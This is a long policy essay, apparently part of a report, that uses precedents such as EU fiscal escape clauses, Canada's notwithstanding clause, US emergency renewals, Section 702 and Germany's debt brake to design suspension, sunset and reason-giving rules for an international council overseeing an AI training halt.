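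If a clause's limits are too tight, governments can end up acting outside it. In 2020 Panama's escape clause allowed the government to exceed its deficit limit by 2% of GDP, and the National Assembly passed a law allowing more. Peru's escape clause set conditions for returning to the rule, but the government suspended the rule by decree instead of using the clause. Gbohoui and Medas report both cases without treating either as an abuse, and a pandemic is a fair reason to need more room than a drafter expected. For an AI council, a quick way to request a larger allowance, with the run stopped in the meantime, is better than a loose limit.

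### How Europe's suspensions changed purpose

The EU's largest suspension began in March 2020, when the EU activated its *general escape clause* because of the pandemic and excused all its members from the adjustments the budget rules would have required. Gbohoui and Medas note that the activation had no explicit end date and depended on conditions. The suspension lasted until the end of 2023. By then the pandemic had eased, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine and high energy prices had given governments a new reason to continue.

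In April 2020 the IMF projected that public debt in advanced economies would rise by more than 17% of GDP that year. Much of that increase would have happened under any rule, because the recession reduced tax revenue. The return to the rules has not reversed the trend in Europe. In November 2026 the European Commission forecast that EU debt as a whole would keep growing relative to GDP, according to EUbusiness' *States urged to act on EU policy priorities and control public finances* (2026). Nobody can say how much of this growth comes from the suspension, because there has also been a war, higher defense budgets and rising interest costs since then.

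The EU's budget rules, rewritten in 2024, have two escape clauses (Bruegel, 2025): a general one for a deep recession across the EU or the euro area, and a *national escape clause* for trouble in one country. A country can use the national clause only if exceptional circumstances outside its control have a major effect on its public finances and the extra spending doesn't endanger those finances over the medium term. Ministers must also set a time limit, according to a document from the Council of the EU. The 2020 suspension didn't have one, which was its most obvious fault.

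In March 2025 the Commission invited all members to use the national clause at the same time, for extra defense spending of up to 1.5% of GDP a year. Eighteen countries had joined by October 2026, and Italy became the 19th in November. A clause meant for one country's emergency became a common policy for most of the EU, although Russia was arguably an emergency for all of them.

The purpose then widened, much as it had in 2022. In June 2026 the Commission said that countries could extend an existing defense clause to cover spending that reduces dependence on fossil fuels, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission grants limited fiscal flexibility to EU countries*. This spending has its own limit of 0.3% of GDP a year and 0.6% in total over 2026 to 2028, and Xinhua's *European Commission backs Italy's bid for defense, energy spending flexibility* (2026) reports that it counts toward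 the original 1.5%. The extension therefore changed the grounds for the suspension without changing its size. In *2026 European Semester*, the EESC, an advisory committee of employers, unions and other groups, asks the Commission to treat the clause as a temporary emergency instrument. Di Capua (2026) reports in *Ok Ue all’Italia sulla clausola di flessibilità per difesa ed energia* that Italy's finance minister has meanwhile called the clause an integral part of the country's 2027 budget law.

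In the Commission's November assessment of 16 euro countries' 2027 budget plans, half of the countries using the clause were at risk of breaking the rules (five of ten), and so were half of those not using it (three of six). This doesn't support the conclusion that countries using the clause have stopped taking the rules seriously, although the sample is tiny and those countries had more room to begin with.

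Governments have also been slow to take up the energy option. By September only Italy and Greece had applied, and Euractiv's *Crise énergétique* attributes the others' reluctance to fear of how bond markets would react. A government that borrows too much pays higher interest, so it has a reason to restrain itself even when the rules are relaxed. A developer whose halt has been suspended has no such reason, and its investors may well reward it for training faster.

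An AI clause should therefore tie each suspension to the reason the council gave for it. If the council lets a run continue to help respond to a cyberattack and the attack ends on day 20, the suspension should end then too. A developer with another reason to continue the run can make a new request.

### The last day and the way back

The simplest rule is that any run still under way stops on the last day of the suspension. Europe's defense clause is looser, because contracts that a government signs before the end of 2028 remain eligible even if the payments come later. That is sensible for tanks, which take years to build, but letting an AI developer finish any run begun in time would defeat the purpose of the time limit. The developer could start a 90-day run on day 59 of a 60-day suspension and, with 100,000 chips, perform another 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

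Gbohoui and Medas warn against returning to a budget rule too abruptly, since sudden cuts can harm the economy. A sudden stop to training does much less harm, because the developer only loses the few hours of work since the last saved copy and pays for idle chips.

Budget rules differ in what a government must do after suspending them. Panama's escape clause gave it three years to get back within its limits, with no need to make up for the extra borrowing. Honduras had two years to bring its deficit back down to 1% of GDP. Switzerland, which is stricter, records extraordinary spending in a separate account and must run surpluses to bring that account back to zero over six years. Germany's debt brake also requires a repayment plan.

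A council could copy the Swiss account by deducting any computation above the normal limit from what the developer may use later. This would discourage developers from asking for more than they need. But it would work less well than in a budget, where a surplus cancels a deficit, because a developer that trains less next year still has the model it trained this year.

The rules for returning to compliance therefore have to cover the model itself. Within, say, a week of the suspension's last day, the developer should stop using the model, delete all but one copy and let inspectors check its records. The technical body would keep the remaining copy for the follow-up tests and then delete it, unless the council votes to release it. A developer that doesn't complete these steps shouldn't be eligible for another suspension.

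### Postponing the blame

A short suspension lets officials present an override as a postponement. They can tell critics that they haven't released the model and have only allowed 60 more days of work while they study it. This sounds more cautious than saying they let the run continue, but it is close to false if 60 days is enough to finish the training.

A suspension can also leave the hard decision to someone else. Heimberger argues that the defense clause only delays the need to raise taxes or cut other spending until after 2028. Many of the ministers who approved it will have left office by then. A council member whose term ends in March has a similar reason to prefer a suspension that ends in April, because she can please the developer now and leave her successor to deal with it when the halt returns.

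Sometimes a postponement is honest because the evidence really is on its way. A drafter can make dishonest postponement harder by requiring suspensions to end before the terms of most of the members who voted for them. The council should also have to name, at the start, the test result that would justify keeping the halt off after the suspension ends. Outsiders can then see whether the members were wrong, and a successor who lets the halt return can cite the standard the council set.

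### Making an extension harder than the first grant

Automatic return prevents routine override only if extensions are hard to get. If each request for another 60 days succeeds with probability *e*, the suspension lasts 60/(1 − *e*) days on average. That is 75 days if one request in five succeeds, 120 if half succeed, and 600 if nine in ten succeed, in which case the original end date does little to limit the suspension.

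A high *e* is likely because by the last day the developer has spent more money, the model is closer to completion, and usually nothing terrible has happened. The absence of harm will persuade people, but it is weak evidence of safety, since a dangerous model in custody would also have done no harm yet. Gbohoui and Medas recommend that an extension follow the same principles as the first activation, with a revised plan for returning to the rule, outside scrutiny and parliamentary approval. For an AI halt, the same test is too easy to pass, because the pressure to approve has grown since the first activation.

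The clause could make extensions harder to obtain through the scope of the suspension as well as the vote at expiry. It could require a new test result before any extension and keep the run stopped while members consider the request. It could also halve the compute allowance with each extension. If the first allowance is *A*, the total after any number of extensions is *A* + *A*/2 + *A*/4 and so on, which never reaches 2*A*. A run that began with an allowance of 10% would then stay below 20% in total, however many extensions the council granted. For this to work, a new request for the same model, or for one that starts from its weights, has to count as an extension. Otherwise the developer could let the suspension lapse and apply again for the full amount.

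## Using sunset and renewal votes

Halving the compute allowance makes an extension less valuable, but the clause must also specify which side must win the extension vote. That depends on whether the sunset (expiry date) applies to the override or to the halt rule.

### The same vote, opposite results

Suppose a 15-member council needs eleven votes to renew either an override or the halt rule itself, and nine members want a halted run to continue while six want it stopped. An expiring override would fall two votes short of renewal, and the halt would return. With the same split, an expiring halt rule would fall five votes short, and every run it had stopped could resume.

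The results differ whenever neither side has eleven votes, that is, when five to ten members favor development. If each member independently favors it with probability 0.6, that happens about 77% of the time. Under a simple majority, the position of the sunset matters much less.

Repeated votes also put whichever side has to keep winning at a disadvantage. If a halt rule needs renewing every year and each vote has a 90% chance of success, it has a 35% chance of surviving ten votes and a 12% chance of surviving twenty. These figures are probably too low, because a council that renewed the rule last year is likely to do so again. But Scher and colleagues expect a halt might have to last for decades, and a yearly vote would give its opponents dozens of chances to end it.

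### Canada's five-year override

Section 33 of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, known as the notwithstanding clause, is an override with a sunset. It lets Parliament or a provincial legislature declare, by an ordinary majority, that a law applies even if it conflicts with certain rights, including freedom of religion and equality. The declaration lapses after five years unless the legislature enacts it again. Five years is also normally the longest a legislature can sit, so there is an election before each renewal.

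Quebec has let one well-known override lapse and renewed another. In 1988 the Supreme Court of Canada struck down the province's ban on commercial signs in languages other than French, and Quebec used the clause to keep the ban for outdoor signs. In 1993, months before that override would have expired, the legislature passed a milder law that needed no override. Keeping the ban would have required a new vote, which the government chose not to seek. The deadline was not the only pressure, since a United Nations committee had also criticized the ban that year.

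The later case is Bill 21, a 2019 law that bars some public employees, including teachers, from wearing religious symbols at work. Macfarlane (2026), in *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong*, points out that Quebec attached the clause before any court had ruled on the law. The governing party won a larger majority in 2022, and the legislature renewed the override in 2024, extending it to 2029.

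On November 27, 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada upheld most of the law in *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)*. Six of the seven judges found that Quebec had validly used its override power. All seven agreed that the law could not bind members of the legislature, because the override clause does not cover democratic rights. Three judges would have struck down central parts of the law for violating a separate guarantee of sex equality (Rovinsky, 2026, *The Charter's Missing Safeguard*).

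Four judges also held that a court can declare a law inconsistent with the Charter while an override keeps it in force. Lawyers interviewed for *SCC's Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses* (Mach, 2026) said this could prompt more challenges. According to *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding* (Hartery, 2026), the court will return to the question in March 2027, when it hears a Saskatchewan case largely about such declarations.

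A court's declaration that a law violates rights leaves the law in force, but it could change the next renewal vote because legislators would have to vote for the law despite the court's finding. An AI council could get a similar benefit by having its technical body publish a finding on each released model before the renewal vote.

Such findings may not fix a weakness that Rovinsky identifies. The politicians who accepted the clause in 1982 expected elections to discourage its use, but when most voters support restricting a minority's rights, they can reward the government for renewing it. An AI council has the same problem if most of its members expect to profit from a run and most of the people at risk live elsewhere. A sunset makes the council vote again without changing its membership.

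### American emergencies that renew by notice

The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 was meant to stop emergencies from lasting indefinitely. A Senate committee had found four old emergencies still in effect, including Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933, as Little recounts for History.com. The act ended them and made each new emergency lapse after a year unless the president renewed it. But to renew one, the president only has to publish a notice and send it to Congress.

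The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 emergencies declared by June 24, 2026. Presidents had declared or renewed 47 of them within the previous year, and the status of several others is unclear. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* reports at least 48 in force, the oldest dating from the Iran hostage crisis of November 1979. In September 2026 President Trump renewed the emergency declared after the September 11, 2001, attacks for the 25th year in a row (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*).

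Some renewals seem to be purely habitual. A 2014 order ended the substantive provisions of a 2003 emergency concerning Iraq, yet presidents have kept renewing the emergency, most recently in May 2026. Another emergency, declared over Iranian oil in 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice was late, but the president renewed it anyway.

The act also required both chambers of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending each emergency. Neither chamber held such a vote until 2019. Congress could originally end an emergency by a majority vote in both chambers without the president's consent, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that this kind of legislative veto was unconstitutional. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) explains that Congress now needs two thirds of each chamber to end an emergency if the president vetoes the measure.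 In 2019, majorities of both chambers voted to end an emergency at the southern border, but President Trump vetoed the measure and the emergency continued. The COVID-19 emergency is the only one on the Brennan Center's list that Congress ended, which it did in April 2023 with a resolution that President Biden signed.

Congress can disable its own deadlines. The National Emergencies Act gives members a fast route to a vote on ending an emergency, with time limits counted in calendar days. In March 2025 the House adopted a rule that the remaining days of its session would not count as calendar days for resolutions to end certain emergencies used to justify tariffs. An AI clause should set a specific expiry date and bar the council from changing how days are counted.

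A long-running emergency isn't necessarily an abuse. Many of those on the list are the legal basis for sanctions that both parties support, and Congress could have put those sanctions into permanent law. But the annual deadline doesn't separate the useful emergencies from the stale ones, because either kind is very easy for a president to renew. Diamond notes that Trump extended an energy emergency in January 2026 without further explanation. The law professors Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver want short expiry periods and approval by Congress, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026).

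An AI council would make an equivalent mistake if it let the chair renew an override by notice unless ten members objected. The override would still formally have a sunset, but members who wanted to restore the halt would have to win the vote.

### Raising the majority with each renewal

The law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter sunset in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). After a major terrorist attack, the president could use emergency powers alone for about a week while Congress considered the matter. A simple majority could then approve the powers for two months. Under what Ackerman calls a "supermajoritarian escalator," continuing them would take 60% of the votes for the next two months, 70% for the two after that, and 80% for every further extension.

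Ackerman gives two main reasons for raising the vote threshold at each renewal. First, a majority may keep renewing an emergency because nobody wants to be blamed if an attack follows its end, and a rising threshold lets a smaller minority end it each time. Second, the president would have a reason to use the powers moderately, because he would know that he needed the opposition's votes within months. Ackerman would also give opposition members a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, so that they have their own information when they vote.

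South Africa's constitution has a milder version. Under section 37, a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, by up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of all 400 members (201 votes), and each later one needs 60% (240 votes). The Assembly must hold a public debate before each extension, and courts can review whether the emergency is valid.

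During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government avoided these votes by declaring a state of disaster under an ordinary law. A minister extended it each month by notice until April 2022. A disaster law was a reasonable choice for a pandemic, and it did not give the government every power available in an emergency. Still, strict renewal rules do little if officials can get most of the powers they need under another law that is easier to renew.

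Ackerman's percentages work out to 8, 9, 11 and 12 votes on the 15-member council. If each successful council vote authorizes the override for 60 days and members never change their minds, the level of support determines how long the override lasts.

| Members who support the override | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | It never begins |
| 8 | 60 days |
| 9 or 10 | 120 days |
| 11 | 180 days |
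| 12 or more | Until support falls |

A narrow majority can thus deal with an urgent problem, but only broad agreement can keep a run going for long. Eight votes may be too few for the first release, however, since a model can complete its training in 60 days. A drafter could instead start at 11 votes and then raise the requirement to 12, 13 and 14. Bloc voting also weakens the escalator. If the council votes in three groups of five, two groups can meet the first two thresholds but need the third group for the later ones, so the four steps are effectively two.

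### Whether a rising majority makes sense

An obvious objection to Ackerman is that the rising majority requirement can end emergency powers while the danger continues. If terrorists are still planning attacks after six months, 79% of Congress may be right to want the powers and still lose. Ackerman answers that emergency powers are for the aftermath of an attack, when the government has to prevent a second strike and reassure a frightened public. He thinks a permanent threat calls for ordinary laws with ordinary safeguards. If another major attack occurs, Congress can declare a new emergency.

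David Cole, in *The Priority of Morality* (2004), doubts that politicians will do much to restrain emergency powers. These powers often fall on foreigners and minorities, whose suffering loses legislators few votes. Cole trusts courts more than Ackerman does. Ackerman replies that judges have a poor record of resisting governments during a crisis. He would have them enforce the deadlines and vote counts, which are much easier to rule on than whether an emergency is justified.

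Emergency powers are supposed to protect people from a danger, so letting them expire while the danger persists leaves people exposed. This objection to sunset clauses does not apply to an AI override. An override removes a protection that returns when the clause takes effect, so a persistent danger is a reason to let the override expire.

Applied to AI, the objection is that a lasting false alarm does not become more accurate with time. Suppose a test wrongly flags a harmless medical model, and twelve members understand this. When the escalator raises the requirement to 13 votes, the model stops again although nobody has learned anything new about it. Adapted to this case, Ackerman's reply is that a council that keeps renewing an override for the same reason should correct the test. That works only if members can change the test within the first few renewals and with no more votes than they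 already have. Otherwise the developer loses the use of a harmless model because the council was slow to correct the test.

Suspensions also differ from emergency powers in what remains after they expire. Police have to stop using emergency powers that lapse, but a trained model still exists, so the escalator needs the rules on custody and deletion that apply to any suspension. Another difference is that the opposition in Ackerman's Congress has a political interest in finding fault with the president, while council members may prefer not to find fault with one another, especially if each expects to need an override someday.

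A rising threshold does give the developer an incentive, much like the one Ackerman describes, to share test results and stay well within its limits, because it knows in advance that it must win over more skeptical members. But those members also gain bargaining power. When renewal requires twelve votes, any four members can block it and demand something unrelated in return for their support, such as access to the developer's chips.

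### What deadlines did for Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from US companies without a separate court order for each target. It has long been subject to sunset votes, and its supporters, who see it as protection, have to win a new vote every few years to keep it. Privacy advocates see it as an override of the usual warrant requirement, and the same deadline limits how long that override lasts. People could split over an AI halt rule in a similar way, with a safety campaigner seeing it as protection and a developer seeing it as an exception to the normal freedom to train.

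Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The 2012 renewal changed almost nothing, whereas the 2024 law, which lasted only two years, made 56 changes, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* (2026). Committees in both chambers held hearings before the next deadline. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (2026) complains that every witness at the House hearing was a critic. The deadlines gave Congress repeated occasions to examine the program, though CyberScoop reports that supporters and critics still disagree about how to interpret the figures on its use.

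As the 2026 deadline approached, the arguments had less to do with the evidence. Guariglia (2026) describes in *Keep Pushing* how an overnight standoff in April ended in a ten-day extension. A further extension lasted until June 12. The Brennan Center argues in *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* that congressional leaders used the threat of a lapse to push renewals that nobody could amend. Democrats made their votes depend on who would lead the intelligence agencies. After the law expired, Trump announced that he would approve a renewal only alongside an unrelated elections bill, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026).

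On June 11 the House rejected another short extension, and the law lapsed the next day for the first time. Collection continued under existing orders, which remain in effect until they expire (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). The surveillance court had reportedly approved a year of collection in March, and *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the end date as March 17, 2027. Roll Call reported that Congress had lost its sense of urgency within five weeks, even though the Speaker of the House had warned that about 65% of the president's daily security briefing depended on the program.

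Supporters then looked for another bill to carry the renewal. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that by November they hoped to put it in the annual defense bill before a new Democratic majority, which would probably demand reforms, took over. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the question was unsettled as of November 18.

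A halt rule with a sunset needs a similar transition clause. Without one, a developer could wait for the rule to lapse and restart its run the next day. If halts already in force continue for nine months after the rule lapses, members have time to negotiate, and nobody can get an immediate release by blocking the renewal vote. But the clause also weakens the deadline, as Congress's lost urgency shows. An override should have no such clause, because the runs it allows have to stop on its last day.

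### The whaling moratorium

The ban on commercial whaling was adopted with a review deadline but no sunset. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, a body of member governments, voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. The text required the commission to assess the effects by 1990 and consider other limits, but the ban would not lapse if the review was late or the members disagreed. Changing the limits takes three quarters of the votes cast for or against, and the ban is still in place.

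In 2018 Japan proposed allowing some commercial whaling again and lost by 27 votes to 41. The proposal needed a three-quarters majority, or 51 of those 68 votes. If renewing the ban had required the same majority, its 41 supporters would have been ten votes short and the ban would have ended. The lack of a sunset clause has therefore preserved a ban that most members support but that could not win a supermajority today.

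Critics can reasonably object that the default ban on commercial whaling has outlived its original reason. The International Whaling Commission accepted a scientific method for setting safe catches in 1994, and some whale populations have recovered, but many members now oppose commercial whaling on principle. An AI halt rule without a sunset could also outlast the danger that justified it.

Countries that could not get the votes to lift the whaling ban avoided it in other ways. Norway lodged a formal objection, which the whaling convention allows, and so was never bound. Japan kept catching whales under permits for scientific research, and in 2014 the International Court of Justice found that its Antarctic program did not qualify. In 2019 Japan left the commission and openly resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The ban still greatly reduced whaling worldwide, and a few countries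 whaling outside it do limited damage. But a single country training a dangerous model outside an AI treaty might defeat the treaty's purpose.

### Should the halt rule itself expire?

Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) makes the best general case for temporary laws. When legislators face a new risk they understand poorly, a temporary law lets them act now and decide again when they know more. It also reduces the damage from a panicked first response. Ranchordás's *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014) argues that expiry dates can help regulation keep up with new technology if lawmakers evaluate the results before they vote. Both arguments apply well to AI, because today's tests may be useless in three years.

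In *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), Rebecca Kysar uses American tax law to argue against sunset clauses. Each expiry date gives politicians another chance to extract support from whoever needs the renewal, and lobbyists another fee. Temporary tax breaks can also hide the long-term cost of a policy that everyone expects to continue. With a halt rule, most of the money would be on the side that wants it to lapse, so repeated votes would probably favor the developers.

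The benefits Gersen describes come from looking at the evidence again, which a council can do without risking the whole rule. It could hold a compulsory vote every two years on whether to change the trigger, with the existing rule continuing if no proposal gets enough votes. The review conferences in MIRI's earlier treaty are similar. A council that fears it will neglect an outdated test could also have a lower computation limit apply until it approves a new one. Failing to agree would then make the rule stricter, but it would also stop more harmless work.

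The strongest reason for a sunset on the rule is that some governments may refuse to sign a permanent halt but accept one for a fixed term. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for an initial period of 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. If governments will only agree to a fixed term, it should be long, and renewal should need only a simple majority, with the supermajority requirement kept for overrides.

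### Who has to put their name to a renewal

A sunset makes politicians take responsibility again only if renewal requires a recorded vote. When the president renews an emergency by notice, members of Congress can avoid taking any position. When a legislature has to reenact an override, as Quebec's did in 2024, every member present goes on record as supporting it or not. Members who joined after the first vote can no longer say they inherited the decision. The effect on those who voted for the original override is less certain, because voting against renewal may look like admitting a mistake.

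Putting a renewal inside a larger bill also makes it less clear who is responsible for it. In December 2023 Congress extended Section 702 for four months in the annual defense bill, so members could explain their vote as support for soldiers' pay. Quebec went much further in 1982, when it used a single act to apply the notwithstanding clause to all its existing laws. The legislature routinely included the clause in new laws until 1985. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted this blanket use in 1988 but did not let the override apply retroactively.

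Renewing overrides by notice or within a large bill makes routine override more likely. A notice is easiest to issue when nobody is paying attention, and a large bill passes because of everything else in it. Suppose an AI council votes on renewing 20 overrides in one motion, and a member thinks 19 of the runs are harmless. She will probably vote yes, even though this lets the dangerous run continue. If the council has to vote on each run separately, she can reject that one without stopping the others. The clause should require a separate named vote for each run, on a motion that contains nothing else, and let the override lapse if the vote does not take place.

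## Requiring reasons for an override

A separate named vote on each run records who released it but not why, so a clause can also require the council to give reasons. Members might write these before or after the vote. The reasons can address the facts of the run or repeat a set formula, like the wording American law supplied for suspending the deficit limits. The council can publish them or keep them secret. The clause can let an outside body reject bad reasons or leave the council to judge its own.

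A requirement to give reasons can be either a duty to explain or a legal test. The council can meet a duty to explain by publishing even a poor explanation. Under a legal test, the override has no effect if a court or reviewer finds the explanation inadequate. OpenAI's rival-release clause imposes only a duty to explain, since nobody outside the company can reject its public acknowledgment.

### When having to explain improves a decision

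In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on how people's judgment changes when they expect to have to justify it. They found that this expectation improves judgment only under fairly narrow conditions. People think more carefully when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed and cares more about accuracy and sound method than about getting a particular answer. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it, because that takes less effort. Those who have already committed to a position mostly look for arguments to defend it.

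An override clause should therefore require a draft statement before the vote. The unknown audience is harder to arrange, because council members know what the halted developer and its government want. One solution is to choose a reviewer by lot from a standing panel after the vote, so members can't tailor their statements to a particular person. This won't help with a delegate whose government has told her how to vote, since she isn't forming an opinion.

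*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, by Tetlock and Mellers, applies the same research to intelligence analysts. In some experiments, accountability made people estimate probabilities more accurately and take contrary evidence more seriously. In others, it made them stick with failing projects, avoid risk or give weight to irrelevant details. Tetlock and Mellers also point out that when the evidence is ambiguous, accountability can't prevent mistakes and only changes which ones people make. For example, an analyst who fears missing a secret nuclear program will raise more false alarms. Members who refuse an override should therefore have to give reasons too, or the council will probably refuse more often without getting better at recognizing danger.

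Professionals don't always respond to accountability as students do in a laboratory. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) had advertising agency staff take part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasize the most accurate information, and sometimes led them to favor what was acceptable to the people they answered to. Hall (2015) lists wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations among the side effects of accountability that researchers have found.

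Researchers disagree about whether to judge people on their method or their results. Results depend partly on luck, and people can manipulate them. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company Heinz who earned bonuses only if profits rose each year and shifted shipment dates to produce the rise. But judging people on method can encourage "bureaucratic rituals" that look rigorous and achieve little. In a later ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, those judged on accuracy predicted better than those judged on method, though those judged on method shared more useful knowledge with others. An AI council can use both by reviewing the reasons for an override before a run resumes and comparing them with the follow-up tests later.

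### A German court rejects the reasons

Germany's *debt brake*, in its constitution since 2009, limits federal borrowing to 0.35% of GDP a year, adjusted for the business cycle. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, can exceed the limit in a natural disaster or an unusual emergency beyond the government's control that substantially harms public finances. This takes a majority of all members, which was 369 of 736 in 2022. The Bundestag must also adopt a plan for repaying the money.

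In April 2021 the Bundestag declared a pandemic emergency for that year, which allowed it to authorize an extra 60 billion euros of borrowing. The government turned out not to need the money. In early 2022 a newly elected Bundestag transferred the unused borrowing authority to a climate fund, for use in later years, and backdated the change to 2021. The opposition Christian Democrats challenged this in court.

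On November 15, 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court declared the transfer void. Its summary, *Second Supplementary Budget Act 2021 is void* (2023), gives three grounds, each sufficient alone. The Bundestag had not shown a link between the pandemic and the planned spending. It had also used an emergency declared for 2021 to pay for later years, and had changed the 2021 budget after 2021 ended. *Why Karlsruhe rejected the German budget* (Uebelmesser, 2023) describes the ruling as a surprise to many people and a very strict interpretation of the debt brake.

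In its *Judgment of 15 November 2023* (2023), the court accepted that the Bundestag had met every condition written in the constitution, since the pandemic was an emergency, enough members had voted for the borrowing and there was a repayment plan. The court inferred a further condition, that the borrowing must serve to overcome the emergency, and required the Bundestag to substantiate that connection.

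The government argued that investment in climate protection and digital technology would help the economy recover from the pandemic. The court found this argument insufficient. The Bundestag had not explained what the fund's earlier pandemic money had achieved, or why 60 billion euros it had once called necessary had gone unspent. Because the fund dated from 2010, the court also required a better explanation of how the fund's programs responded to a crisis that began ten years later.

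The judges asked only whether the Bundestag's assessment was "plausible and tenable" in light of expert opinion, not whether the borrowing was necessary or whether some other policy would have worked better. An AI reviewer could apply the same standard by asking whether a competent expert could reach the council's conclusion from the evidence it cites. The reviewer would not decide whether to release the run.

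The Federal Constitutional Court also held that reasons must become more detailed the longer a crisis lasts and the more often the Bundestag uses the exception. The same rule would suit AI suspensions, because a council that has already approved a run twice will be tempted to copy its earlier statement. At each extension, the council should have to explain what the last one achieved and, if the developer left part of its compute allowance unused, why the developer still needs the full allowance.

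The German procedure would be far too slow for AI. The judgment came 21 months after the transfer, long enough for ten consecutive 60-day suspensions, and the court had refused to block the money in the meantime. A court can cancel unused borrowing authority but cannot undo training, so the reviewer of an AI override has to rule before the run resumes.

### What Germany did next

In December 2023 the Bundestag declared an emergency for 2023, the fourth year in a row, to cover about 45 billion euros of borrowing. Most of it paid for energy subsidies that the judgment had put in doubt. The government also cut the climate fund's spending plans. In November 2024 Chancellor Olaf Scholz dismissed his finance minister, Christian Lindner, and the governing coalition collapsed. Lindner had refused to suspend the debt brake again to pay for aid to Ukraine.

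In March 2025 Germany amended its constitution to exempt defense and some other security spending above 1% of GDP from its borrowing limit, and to let a separate fund borrow 500 billion euros for infrastructure over 12 years. The climate fund that had lost 60 billion in court gets 100 billion of that. The Christian Democrats, who had brought the court case, led the push for the amendment. The outgoing Bundestag passed it because opponents would have had enough seats in the new one to block it.

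The war in Ukraine and doubts about American protection were probably the main causes of the change. But the judgment had also made it harder to borrow by declaring an emergency, which made an amendment more attractive. In Germany, amending the rule is at least harder than using the exception, because an amendment needs two thirds of both houses of parliament. However, a government that borrows for defense above the 1% line no longer has to show an emergency. An AI clause should require a statement of reasons, open to the same review, whenever the council loosens the trigger.

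### Explanations that nobody can reject

The British government sets the Bank of England a target of 2% inflation. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor must write an open letter to the finance minister, and write again after three months if the gap persists. According to HM Treasury's *HMT open letters between the Governor of the Bank of England*, the letter should explain why inflation missed the target, what the Bank is doing about it and how long inflation should take to return to the target. It should also describe the trade-off between controlling inflation and protecting output, and how the Bank's approach meets the government's objectives.

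In 1998 the economist Charlie Bean estimated that inflation would be this far off target 40% to 60% of the time, but the first letter took ten years to arrive, according to Financial News' *Bank of England tells MPs annual remit setting is atypical* (2026). Letters have since become common, and there were at least five exchanges between June 2025 and September 2026.

In his letter of April 30, 2026, the governor, Bailey (2026), explained that inflation had reached 3.3% in March after war in the Middle East raised energy prices. He predicted an average of 3.1% for the second quarter and 3.3% for the third, and acknowledged that the third-quarter forecast was 1.4 points higher than in February. Readers could later check those forecasts. But he promised a return to 2% only "in the medium term." He listed what the Bank considers when choosing the timing of that return, but didn't say how it had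 weighed growth against inflation.

The letter also shows how a true reason can serve as an excuse. Inflation was already 3.0% in February, before the war affected fuel prices. No letter was required then, because inflation was exactly one point above the target. The war pushed it above that threshold, but most of the gap was already there. Bailey did mention high inflation in services, and the Bank had expected the gap to close from April. But in the reply the same day, HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026), the chancellor attributed the expected rise in inflation to energy costs from the war.

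The chancellor can't reject a letter or reverse the Bank's decision on interest rates. In her December 2025 reply, she acknowledged the Bank's reasons and welcomed its view that price pressures were easing (HM Treasury, *CPI inflation*, 2025). Redwood, in *The Bank of England writes another letter*, complains that chancellors often agree with the governor and emphasize the excuses when it suits them. He also thinks a letter could be the last straw for a governor who had badly failed. Inflation has averaged 2.5% since the Bank gained control of interest rates in 1997, down from 7.3% over the previous 30 years, according to the Treasury Committee's *Is the framework for Bank of England independence still fit for purpose* (2026). Nobody can tell how much the letters contributed, because they began at the same time as the Bank's independence. The Bank also uses the letters to explain missed targets,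 which it may not have chosen, whereas a council always chooses an override.

Company codes are a closer comparison in that respect. Under a *comply-or-explain* code, a listed company must follow recommendations, such as having different people as chair and chief executive, or explain why it doesn't. *Corporate Governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) followed 245 British companies from 1998 to 2004. More of them complied over time, but those that departed from the code often gave standard explanations that told investors little, and the explanations did not get much better. A 2009 study of 18 countries, led by the consultancy RiskMetrics for the European Commission, found that in more than 60% of cases where companies departed from a code, they gave no explanation or one that was too general or limited.

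Shareholders are supposed to read companies' explanations for departing from the British corporate governance code and object to bad ones. But *Comply or Explain* (MacNeil and Li, 2006) found that investors tolerated departures more readily when a company's shares were doing well. Governments that profit from a successful AI developer might judge its overrides just as leniently.

The rise in compliance suggests that a duty to explain can discourage exceptions, since some companies may find it easier to comply than to defend themselves. A halted developer is less likely to choose compliance, because writing a page of explanation is far easier than keeping a training run stopped.

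### What an override statement should contain

Suppose a model answers 62% of 300 questions correctly on a test of biological weapons knowledge, and a score of 50% triggers a halt. The council wants to release the run because 100 of the questions leaked into the training data. The model got 94 of those right, but only 92 of the other 200, or 46%. The table compares empty wording with wording that someone could check.

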